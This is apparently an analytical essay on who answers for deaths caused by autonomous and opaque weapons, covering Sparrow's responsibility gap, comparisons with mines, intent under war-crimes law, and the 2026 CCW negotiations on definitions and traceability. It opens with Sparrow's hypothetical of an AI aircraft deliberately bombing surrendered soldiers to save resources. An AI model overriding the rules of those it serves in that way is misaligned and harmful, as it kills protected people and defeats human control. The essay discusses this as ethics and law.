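In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried instead.

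1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it typically causes.
2. The programmers cannot answer for this attack. Either they warned the buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or it learned from experience to do something they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot answer for it, because the machine chose its own target and the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
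4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody else is left, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents for which no one is to blame, and objects only to weapons that normally leave no one to blame for the deaths they cause.

Unforeseeability matters most in Sparrow's argument about the programmers. Sparrow says it is not enough to excuse the commander. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it sometimes kills people nobody meant to kill, using it is like firing long-range artillery. Shells may land off target, and the officer who gives the order accepts that risk and remains responsible. The commander escapes responsibility only if the machine really makes its own choices. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control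 fully but too immature to deserve punishment.

An image classifier with fixed weights has no aims of its own, so by Sparrow's criteria the officer who launches it remains responsible, even if its reasoning is opaque. In the later paper on respect, Sparrow suspects that the argument about responsibility needs a more demanding idea of autonomy than uncertainty about what a weapon will attack. Opacity may still help excuse the programmers, but if they tell the army that they cannot explain the classifier's mistakes, the army takes on the risk by using it anyway.

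### The mine-layer and the missile crew

Suppose a soldier mines a track and a shepherd steps on one of the mines a month later. The manufacturer sold a device that explodes under a certain weight, and the mine worked as designed. The mine itself can't be punished. That leaves the soldier, or the officer who ordered the minefield, and neither can say that the mine made its own choice. The argument meant to show that nobody is responsible therefore fails here, because it can't rule out the commander.

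With a homing missile too, if a crew fires at one radar and the missile hits another, the crew must answer for the decision to fire. They may have a good answer, for instance that they had searched the area and the other radar was silent until after launch. Being responsible in this sense means having to account for a decision, not necessarily deserving punishment.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argues that mines are wrong partly because their users take no responsibility for the decision about who dies. He explains in a note that people still blame the users of indiscriminate weapons for every death because the users could reasonably have expected civilians to die and no one else can plausibly be blamed. This explains why a soldier who lays a mine is responsible when it kills a shepherd, even though nobody chose the shepherd as a target. Someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge at night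 is likewise responsible for harming whoever is driving underneath.

Much of this reasoning carries over to a drone with a trained classifier, though Sparrow doubts that it applies to autonomous weapons. The classifier can no more be blamed than the mine's pressure plate can. Whether the officer could have expected civilian deaths depends on the test results. An officer who knows the classifier's error rate, and roughly how many civilian vehicles use a road, can estimate how many the drones will hit, and so knows more about the likely harm than most people who lay mines. An officer who knows they have no error rate to go on is like a soldier who mines a track without asking who uses it.

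The reasoning fails when an army tests its weapon in good faith but gets misleading results. The army whose classifier mistook lorries carrying pipes for rocket launchers did not know about the flaw. It expected to hit 20 civilian vehicles and hit 98. Its commander plainly answers for accepting the 20 but is harder to blame for the other 78. Mine-layers can seldom claim such surprise, because anyone can find out what sets off a pressure mine. Someone is therefore still responsible when a weapon is opaque, but that person more often has an honest excuse.

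### Whether fair risk matters more than blame

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) think Sparrow is wrong about commanders even if machines become nearly as independent as children. Joseph Kony is responsible for the killings carried out by children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted in central Africa and forced to fight. Anyone who gives a learner the keys to a car and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner can partly drive.

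Some writers accept that autonomous weapons may cause some deaths for which nobody deserves blame, but deny that this makes the weapons wrong. Suppose engineers build a bridge to the required standard, and a flood of a size expected once in 300 years destroys it. Nobody is at fault, because the money needed to make the bridge withstand such a flood had better uses. Someone can also be responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. If a malaria drug causes hallucinations in one patient in a thousand, its maker may owe those patients compensation even though it was right to sell the drug.

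Simpson and Müller therefore think the main question is how reliable a weapon must be. Civilians on the other side must face less risk from it than they would from an all-human force, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. Governments must set and enforce this standard, engineers must meet it, and commanders must keep to the conditions it assumes. Anyone who fails in this is to blame for the deaths that follow. If no one fails and the weapon still kills a civilian, the death is tragic, but no one is to blame for it.

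Simpson and Müller judge a policy by how it distributes risk as well as by how many people die. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, and 20 die. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and 11 die. Simpson and Müller find the second policy objectionable, despite its fewer deaths, because it endangers some people for the benefit of others. They think autonomous weapons can avoid this fault. On their account, the attacker's soldiers gain most, since they are no longer in danger, but the other side's civilians become safer too.

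It is difficult to know whether an opaque weapon makes all of those civilians safer. Suppose human troops would expose 100,000 people in a district to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, so that 100 would die. Drones cut the risk to 1 in 5,000 for 95,000 people but raise it to 1 in 200 for the 5,000 who work on an irrigation project. About 44 people would die instead of 100, but the irrigation workers would face five times the risk they would have faced from the troops. By Simpson and Müller's own standard, those workers have a complaint. Testers could discover the problem by measuring the error rate for irrigation workers separately, but only if someone thought to treat them as a separate group.

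The comparison with human troops is also open to dispute. Simpson and Müller liken the new risk to that of a dam, which might burst but protects a valley from worse floods. However, nobody sends the floods, whereas an army that offers civilians drones instead of soldiers creates both dangers. Sparrow argues in the paper on respect that civilians who prefer the drones have in effect chosen under coercion. A soldier who negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants also could not excuse himself by saying that others usually kill three. These objections are a good reason not to describe the drones as a benefit to the people under them, but they give a commander who is going to attack anyway no reason to choose a weapon that would kill more civilians.

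### Intent, recklessness and surprise

A commander may be morally responsible for a strike and still be very hard to convict, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, shows that the two main treaties set different thresholds for this. They are Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, and the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court. The table applies the report's analysis to a commander whose drone attacks shoppers in a market.

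| Commander's state of mind | Example | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Programs the drone to attack the shoppers | Guilty | Guilty |
| Virtual certainty | Wants to hit a lorry, but is practically sure the drone will attack the shoppers | Guilty | Guilty |
| Recklessness | Knows the drone may well attack shoppers and launches it anyway | Probably guilty | Disputed; many scholars say not guilty |
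| Negligence | Never asks whether the drone can tell shoppers from soldiers | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Unforeseeable accident | Launches a well-tested drone that reacts to something nobody had thought of | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Some countries punish negligent war crimes under domestic law, but most of the argument about opaque weapons concerns recklessness. One view is that knowingly launching such a weapon is enough to make an officer reckless, because they know that nobody can say what will set it off. Kwik (2025) reports in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that many commentators consider it clearly unlawful to deploy a black box without trying to understand it.

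That view is convincing when nobody has tested the weapon properly, but less so after proper testing, because recklessness means taking an unjustified risk that one foresees. An officer who cannot explain a drone's decisions may still have good evidence that it hardly ever makes mistakes on this type of road.

Opacity can also protect the user from conviction. Kwik and Van Engers point out that the International Criminal Court must find that the accused knew the crime would occur "in the ordinary course of events". Even a lower standard, such as knowingly accepting a risk, is not met if the user was unaware of the risk. They cite an American case in which a trader named Coscia used an algorithm to manipulate markets with false orders. The court found that he had intended this, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for software that would do it. If he had only asked for software that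 made as much money as possible, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, intent would have been far harder to prove. Similarly, if an army asks developers for a classifier that misses no rocket launchers, training may produce one that attacks lorries carrying pipes, even though the army did not ask for that.

Causation raises a similar difficulty. If a gust blows a missile into a block of flats beside a military radio station, courts will still treat the person who launched it as the cause, because any reasonable person knows that wind can do this. When nobody can find out what made a drone attack the flats, a court cannot judge whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Kwik and Van Engers suggest that courts might then hesitate to blame the user. The law thus gives commanders a reason to avoid learning too much about their weapons.

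Armies can make it harder for officers to plead ignorance by writing down what they learn about a weapon. According to Bo and colleagues, a legal review before a weapon enters service can lead to a manual that says where soldiers may use it. If the manual allows a drone only at sea, an officer who sends it over a town can hardly claim not to have known the limit.

An unexplained failure also becomes easier to foresee once it has happened a few times. Kwik imagines drones that kill several civilians because a pattern in the local clothing, seen from one angle, misleads the software. Careful testing had not revealed the fault, and Kwik accepts that the first death would be an accident. But several platoons are flying the same drone in the same region, and they could prevent many of the later deaths by reporting the early ones and adjusting. Kwik presents this as good practice, not a binding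 legal duty. Even so, a commander who keeps launching the drones after reports of three unexplained deaths in one valley has foreseen a risk, even if nobody has yet thought of the clothing, and that would affect how a court saw the commander.

Prosecutors might instead turn to command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes they knew, or should have known, their subordinates were committing. This doctrine fits drones badly. On one view Bo and colleagues describe, a human subordinate must have committed a crime, and a drone cannot have a guilty mind. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) also warns against assuming that a commander who knows a system's documented capabilities "should have known" what it would do, since a fast machine may cause harm without warning.

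The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes making states liable for "war torts", without requiring proof that anyone had a guilty mind. A state could then owe the van driver's family compensation even if no individual had committed a crime. Existing law holds states responsible for violations by their forces, but Bo and colleagues find no settled rule for when an unintended strike counts as a violation.

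### A culprit and a reason

Deciding who is liable does not settle what to tell the driver's family. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with swarms of machines in crises, lists two separate gaps, one where nobody can legitimately take the blame for a harm and another where the people involved cannot explain the reason for a decision to others.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, proposes that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. If a general volunteered, victims' families would have someone to hold to account, and Sparrow's worry about punishing officers unfairly would lose some of its force. But the general would know no more than anyone else about why a weapon struck a particular target.

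According to Sparrow, relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. If the army admits that its drone killed the driver, pays compensation and names the officer who launched it, the officer can still give a reason for the attack, perhaps that enemy armour was using the road and the expected civilian deaths seemed proportionate. A gunner whose shell went astray can give the same kind of reason, and so can the soldier whose mine killed the shepherd. None of them can give a reason for killing this person and not another, because they did not have one. To that extent, the families of people killed by opaque weapons are no worse off than many other bereaved families.

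But the shepherd's family can learn that he was killed only because of where he stepped. The drone let hundreds of vehicles pass and attacked one white van, so something about the van or its surroundings made the difference, possibly the ladder on its roof. If nobody can find out, the driver's family cannot argue that a ladder is a stupid reason to kill a man. His brother, who owns the same model of van, cannot tell whether to take his ladder off or stop driving.

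Mines and stray shells do not cause this loss. It is separate from inaccuracy, since it would remain even if the drone killed fewer people than any other weapon. If a soldier had shot the driver and died an hour later, the family might also never have learned why. But the soldier could have given a reason, true or false, for others to examine. With the drone, there may be nothing to examine until engineers have run experiments. If these show that the ladder triggered the strike, the family has much of the explanation it lacked. The loss is smaller than the loss of the driver, and an army that keeps good records can often repair it.

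### If the less explainable weapon is more accurate

The Asser Institute (2024), a research centre for international law in The Hague, points out that readable software may make more mistakes than opaque software, but that it is harder to hold the user to account when opaque software goes wrong. In *Performance or Explainability?*, Kwik and Van Engers (2023) conclude that the law of war demands a minimum of both performance and explainability. They argue that performance should take priority once a weapon meets both minimums.

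For a commander who has to attack tonight, this order of priority seems right. Suppose an opaque drone would hit 10 civilian vehicles on a road and a readable one would hit 20, and both would destroy the same number of tanks. A commander who chose the readable drone would sacrifice the people in 10 more vehicles so that investigators could explain the deaths afterwards. Few drivers on that road would agree to this. The rule of precautions also favours the opaque drone.

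But the figures must be right for the road in question, and an explanation can change which drone is safer. Suppose engineers know that 15 of the readable drone's 20 mistakes would be strikes on milk tankers, which it confuses with military fuel lorries, and that the tankers finish their rounds by nine in the morning. If the attack can wait until ten, the readable drone will hit about 5 civilian vehicles. Nobody has found a pattern in the opaque drone's 10 mistakes, so the commander cannot plan around them, and the readable drone is now the safer choice despite its worse test result.

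Officials buying drones for a long war have a further reason to value explanations, because engineers may be able to use them to trace and correct a drone's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a readable drone hits 20 civilian vehicles in the first month, then 10, 5 and 3 as engineers correct it, while an opaque drone hits 10 every month. The opaque drone will have hit fewer in total after three months, 30 against 35, but more after four, 40 against 38. Developers can improve opaque software too, by retraining it on the pictures it got wrong, provided that the drones send those pictures back.

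## Where treaty drafts and military rules draw the line

Governments negotiating about autonomous weapons have to settle which weapons they mean. Most of the negotiation takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and a few other types. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. On 4 September 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts finished three years of work on a set of possible treaty elements. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of machine-generated transcripts, covers the last week of bargaining. Because the main official definitions do not depend on whether a weapon can be explained, the delegates argued separately about which weapons to include and whether anyone must be able to explain them.

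### Five weapons under four definitions

The ICRC has the widest definition. It counts a mine as a crude autonomous weapon because whoever lays the mine does not choose the victim. The Pentagon's 2023 directive covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves but exempts mines, probably because mines like the CAPTOR would otherwise be covered.

In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva group, the United States said that its definitions focus on whether people "can rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets". It rejects any definition based on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. This avoids having to decide how many rules a program needs before it counts as intelligent. It also puts the Harpy in the same class as the Zaporizhzhia drone, although only the Harpy's target profile was written by people.

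The Geneva group's description is similar. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A weapon fits this description even if people have set the parameters of its targets in advance. The draft of 5 June 2026 excluded systems for which people have determined the specific target.

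According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on 4 September that a weapon falls within the definition if the people planning or carrying out an attack have named a class of targets and the weapon finds members of that class, but not if they have identified a particular enemy formation and the weapon attacks only that formation. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction.

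Delegates also argued about when people must have determined the target. One proposal added the words "the moment of engagement" to the exclusion. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation objected that people make the critical judgement when they pick the target, regardless of when the weapon acts on it. If a crew fires a missile at an identified frigate and the missile locks on half an hour later, the crew's choice is enough to exclude the missile under the original wording. The added words would let someone argue that the seeker's lock-on, rather than the crew's choice, determined the target.

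In den Bosch added that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what engineers designed it for. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion. The same missile may be able to follow one frigate the crew picked or to search for any frigate of that class. Its capabilities are identical on both flights, but people leave the individual target open only on the second. In den Bosch told delegates to read the exclusion's two sentences together, but that does not settle how to classify such a missile.

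The group treats mines as a matter for existing law, since the CCW already has a protocol on them. A pressure mine might fall outside the definition anyway, because closing a switch probably doesn't amount to identifying a target. The CAPTOR seems to meet every part of the definition.

China's definition is much narrower. Chinese diplomats have consistently said that these weapons must stay under meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. But in a 2018 position paper, China limited its definition to weapons with five features. They are lethal, carry out the whole task without human intervention or control, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from their surroundings, extending their abilities beyond what people expected.

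An ordinary pressure mine arguably has the first four features in China's definition, so only the requirement to evolve excludes it. That requirement also excludes a drone if engineers froze its model's weights before launch. Of the four definitions, only China's mentions learning, so it comes closest to the idea that a new type of software needs a new category, but no army is known to use a weapon it covers.

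| Weapon | ICRC | Pentagon directive | Geneva group, 2026 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Yes | Exempt, as a mine | Doubtful; mine rules apply | No, it does not learn |
| CAPTOR mine | Yes | Exempt, as a mine | Seems to fit; mine rules apply | No |
| Missile fired at an identified radar | No | No, semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone with a fixed classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

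A week after the group finished, the American delegate praised it for describing what is "distinctive as compared to other types of weapons", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The distinctive feature in the group's definition is that the weapon picks the individual target from a class. The Harpy could do that long before drones carried trained classifiers.

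### How the law singled out mines

Russia wanted the group's report to say that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". The United States replied that some rules do depend on the technology, since mines and incendiary weapons have their own protocols. In den Bosch dropped the phrase from the draft of 3 September, and Russia asked for it to be restored. Both delegations had a point, since the general rules on attacks cover every weapon and states have also written special rules for particular types. The rules on mines show what states objected to in a weapon that nobody fires at a target.

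The earliest of these rules date from 1907, after drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War kept sinking neutral ships once the war had ended. A convention signed at The Hague banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also banned torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target.

The CCW's 1996 protocol added numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Armies must also record where they have laid mines, which makes the mines traceable only in the sense that people can find them. No rule requires armies to explain why a mine killed one person and not another, presumably because the reason is already known.

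The 1997 treaty defines the mines it bans as those designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". That wording allows a soldier to watch a path and set off a charge by hand, but it prohibits rigging the same charge to explode when someone steps on it. It would also prohibit a mine with a camera that recognised enemy uniforms perfectly and could print a record of how it identified them, because a person's presence would still set it off. The treaty therefore separates weapons by who or what triggers them, much as the first premise of the case for a new category does, but it prohibits the oldest and simplest device, the mine triggered by its victim.

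In August 2026 the ICRC proposed applying this wording to autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to prohibit any autonomous weapon that would be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. It would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. By contrast, a civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only until they get off, and an autonomous weapon might strike it after that.

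The first ban would cover the drone in Wood's headquarters example no matter how well its makers could explain it. It would not cover an opaque drone that targets only tanks. The ICRC relies on its other proposed ban for that drone, which prohibits weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC treats danger to people and unexplained effects as separate grounds for prohibition, and it borrows only the first from the law on mines.

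Five countries recently left the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Their governments argued that they could not give up a means of defence that their likely attacker keeps, and did not claim that mines had become better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

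These withdrawals suggest that public repugnance may not be enough to make a ban on autonomous weapons last. Most people find mines at least as repugnant, and the case against mines rests on decades of casualties. A ban on drones would face the same pressure if a neighbour refused to join it. But the withdrawals do not show that the ban on mines was a mistake, and most members have stayed.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

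The campaign group Article 36, named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review new weapons, argues for a legal duty of explicability, which would oblige users to know what can set a weapon off. It says states should not allow target profiles that machine learning has produced and nobody can describe, because the user cannot then choose sensible limits on where and for how long to use the weapon. This argument is mainly about what a commander can foresee, and good test results might address much of it.

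In the United Nations transcript for 2 September, Pakistan's delegate defended four terms in the draft by giving each a separate purpose. Commanders have to judge the effects of an attack in advance, which they can do only if the weapon is predictable, and their judgement means little unless the weapon is also reliable. Other paragraphs of the draft required states to hold individuals accountable and to investigate violations, and Pakistan argued that states could not do this after an attack unless the weapon was traceable and explainable. This argument would give some content to the "post-attack" requirements that the ICRC left unspecified.

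The argument is stronger for traceability than for explainability. If there is no record of what a drone detected, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the drone or a howitzer killed somebody. An investigator who has that record can ask who approved the weapon, what the tests showed and whether the commander kept to its limits, even if it's impossible to find out why the classifier gave a van a high score. The answers will often be enough to hold someone accountable, though they won't always be enough to prevent another mistake.

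Several states objected to the terms. Russia said it did not know what they would mean in practice, though it offered to help define them. The United Arab Emirates pointed out that they had no agreed technical or legal definition. Türkiye considered absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and said nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, "human operated or otherwise". It wanted the draft to say "adequately" predictable. The United States denied that humanitarian law contains any abstract requirement to understand a weapon, but was willing to say that people should be able to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to follow the rules on attacks.

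Türkiye's objection is a good argument against demanding perfect foresight, but not against requiring traceability, since an army can keep the pictures and weights of a system that it cannot predict perfectly. The American objection is persuasive about what the law already requires, but states negotiate treaties partly to create new duties.

Delegates also used "traceable" to describe different duties. The British delegate said that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning, and that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the "decision logic" behind its outputs, according to the United Nations transcript. Britain therefore considered it close to "explainable" and suggested keeping only "explainable". A speaker from Nottingham University defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.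 An army could meet the Nottingham definition by saving the drone's picture and score and being able to replay the result, but the British definition would also require it to look for the cause.

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in a January 2026 consultation complained that predictability, traceability and reliability were missing from the draft. By July the draft included all three, along with explainability. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a version that kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". Chile recorded its concern, and Stop Killer Robots said it did not understand why the term had been removed. Britain had proposed keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable" instead.

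The same version included a less noticeable change. Under the earlier draft, states were to ensure that people understood these weapons. The United Nations transcript shows that In den Bosch thought this was hard to guarantee, so under the new wording states were to ensure that the weapons "can be understood". A state whose commander has never read the manual might meet the new wording but not the old.

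The group adopted its report by consensus late the next day. When in den Bosch presented it to the preparatory meeting, the summary mentioned a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, but not traceability or explanation. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. A duty to understand the weapons therefore survived, while explainability was already gone from the draft by the eve of adoption. It is less clear whether the word "traceable" stayed in through the final night.

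The duty that in den Bosch described concerns what a commander should anticipate before a strike. It would help the commander who did not know about the classifier's weakness with lorries carrying pipes. It does little for the van driver's family, who want to know about a strike that has already happened. The report has other elements on responsibility and accountability, but France told the preparatory meeting that the group still had to work out how accountability would operate in practice. France added that the group had not settled how to review modified weapons or how far to let a system change its own mission parameters. The last of these issues is the closest to software that keeps learning.

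Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains that the group's reports are not legally binding, but could become the basis of a treaty or contribute to customary law if states act on them. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and should not lead to a binding treaty.

### Traceability as military policy

Some of the governments that resisted these terms in Geneva had already accepted similar ones at home or through NATO. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for artificial intelligence. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires any artificial intelligence in them to be consistent with the five principles. NATO, whose members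 include the United States and Türkiye, adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability" in 2021.

The Pentagon's principle is mostly about how developers make a system. If a drone mistook a water tank for a fuel tank, investigators should be able to get a list of the training pictures, the test results and the names of those who approved them under the principle. It does not expressly require the drone to send back the picture it acted on. It is also a policy, so a new administration can change it without asking Congress or any other government, and families of the dead cannot sue under it. It is unclear how much weight the principle carries in 2026. In September, American negotiators were still asking for reliability tests and for measures to keep operators from trusting machines too much, but they opposed making understanding a duty separate from the rules on attacks.

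Limits on where and when an army uses a weapon were easier to agree on than explanations of the weapon's reasoning. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the group that the law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon itself, but does require them to control its effects. They can do that by restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation. Singapore opposed demanding more on the practical ground that an air-defence system may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile, so nobody could intervene meaningfully while it operates.

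These limits work even on a weapon nobody can explain, but their strength depends on how binding they are. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would pick and choose among the measures. Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible", which it thought armies could use to excuse unmonitored attacks in heavy fighting.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group passed its elements to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The month before the conference, 163 states had backed a resolution in a United Nations committee calling for such negotiations. But the conference needed consensus, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks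 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The members instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, saying the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. It repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, so both grounds for prohibition will probably come up again in the next round.

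### One comparison, opposite policies

People who believe that autonomous weapons are like mines can argue for banning some of them. In both, a sensor determines who dies, and most states already consider this unacceptable when the sensor is a pressure plate and the victim is a person. The ICRC's borrowed wording follows this reasoning. The argument's weak point is that states banned anti-personnel mines largely because they stay in the ground for decades, while a drone with an hour's battery cannot operate for that long.

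The same likeness can also support leaving the law alone. Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Armies have used machines that select targets since the 1970s, so a more selective machine hardly seems to need a new treaty. But the history of mines weakens this view, because the general rules applied fully to mines too, and states still found that they needed a convention, then a protocol, and finally a ban.

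States that stress how new the weapons are also disagree on policy. Pakistan said that reviewing modified weapons matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon, because a software change can alter what the weapon selects. It wanted firm duties for that reason. India stressed how quickly the technology is changing, but concluded that states should take time to deliberate, avoid stigmatising the technology and leave room for legitimate research. American negotiators wanted milder wording on bias in training data, citing the early stage of state practice.

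A government can therefore change its mind about whether these weapons are new in kind without changing its vote. Its policy depends more on whether it expects the weapons to spare civilians, whether it trusts its rivals to keep a treaty, and how badly it needs drones that work when the enemy jams their radio links. Ukraine has reason to care about all three. Its delegate told the group that requiring predictability and reliability was "ordinary common sense" and that legal reviews matter especially for technology that people do not fully understand. The delegate also said that states must act against bias in the software. But when the group discussed a paragraph against making or stockpiling prohibited autonomous weapons, Ukraine asked whether this meant a ban like those on weapons of mass destruction, and wanted its scope and limits settled first.
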